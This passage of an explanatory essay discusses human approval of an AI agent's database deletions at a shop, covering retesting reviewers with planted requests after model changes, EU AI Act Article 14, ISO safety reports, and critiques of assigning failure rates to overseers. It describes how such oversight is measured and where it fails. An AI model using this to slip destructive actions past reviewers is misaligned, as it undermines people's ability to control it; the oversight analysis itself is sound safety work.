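After a model change, the shop should withdraw the credit until it has checked which evidence still applies. If the model decides when to ask, the shop has to rerun the 149 coverage tests, which a script can do quickly. If the model also writes the requests, the reviewers' results are in doubt too, and retesting them with 36 new planted requests takes 18 weeks. A shop that updates its model every three months would then never have a valid claim. Planting requests more often would shorten the wait but probably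 raise the catch rate above its normal level.

When the shop switches to a new model, it has fewer checks to repeat if a fixed rule triggers the request and the screen shows facts taken from the database. It still has to check how many requests the new model sends, because a team that reliably handled five a day may not handle fifty.

While the credit is withdrawn, the approval step counts as a factor of 1. With only the 30-day undo, which has a factor of 17, the shop would expect to lose data about once in three years instead of once in 20. The shop should therefore take away the agent's permission to delete until the new tests have passed.

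### What law and standards ask

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that works on a shop's order database probably falls outside it, but one that helps a bank assess borrowers may be covered.

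Paragraph 4 of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For some biometric identification systems, the text reproduced by DATUREX requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. A second person who sees the first verdict adds less protection than one who checks separately.

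Article 14 sets no reliability figure for any of these people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how testing under the article may develop, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works in practice. A checklist could confirm that the shop's approval screen has a "refuse" button, but it would take an experiment to measure how often employees press it when they should.

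TR 5469 counts non-technical measures as part of functional safety, which could include a human fallback. But it cautions that a human supervisor sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. Its discussion of supervisors gives no failure probability.

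TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. A technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. The third part was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes planned guidance that includes using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. That would fit a fixed rule in the shop's database server, but it doesn't cover how much the shop can claim for an employee.

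### The case against a number

A failure probability leaves out much of what people contribute. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as work shared among several people over different time scales. One person corrects individual outputs, developers watch for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. An employee who notices that the agent keeps proposing to delete the same table, and corrects its instructions, may prevent more losses than a reviewer who refuses the request every time, but planted requests measure only the reviewer's performance.

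Some decisions also have no correct answer to test against. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase their data, while the accountant wants to keep the invoices in case of a dispute. The shop needs somebody who can weigh the two requests and explain the decision to the customer. To call either choice an error, a tester would have to use the same judgment that the test is supposed to measure.

Setting a target for the miss rate can also distort how reviewers work. A reviewer who refuses every request will catch all the planted ones, so the shop would also have to record how many harmless changes its reviewers refuse. Making the approval screen clearer might be a better use of time than arguing about whether the miss rate is 7% or 9%.

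These objections apply more strongly to claiming credit for the reviewers than to measuring their work. Unless the shop counts misses, it can't tell whether the clearer screen helped. Gaube and colleagues themselves define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The shop can plant test requests to improve its reviewers' work without claiming a risk reduction factor for the reviewers in the safety case.

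In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can end up taking the blame for it, despite having had little control, and that this protects the system and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Tempe crash fits this only in part. Uber's software warned the operator too late, but the operator was also watching a phone, and the NTSB criticised both.

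Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point about organisations that keep a human reviewer in name but give them too little time, evidence or authority.

If the shop's safety case records how many requests each reviewer handles, what the screen shows and how often planted requests get through, it will be harder to blame one employee for a loss that the design made likely. But the same records could be used against an employee who let three planted requests through and then approved a real deletion. The shop could reduce that risk by reporting results for the team as a whole, but it would then take longer to find out who needs more training.
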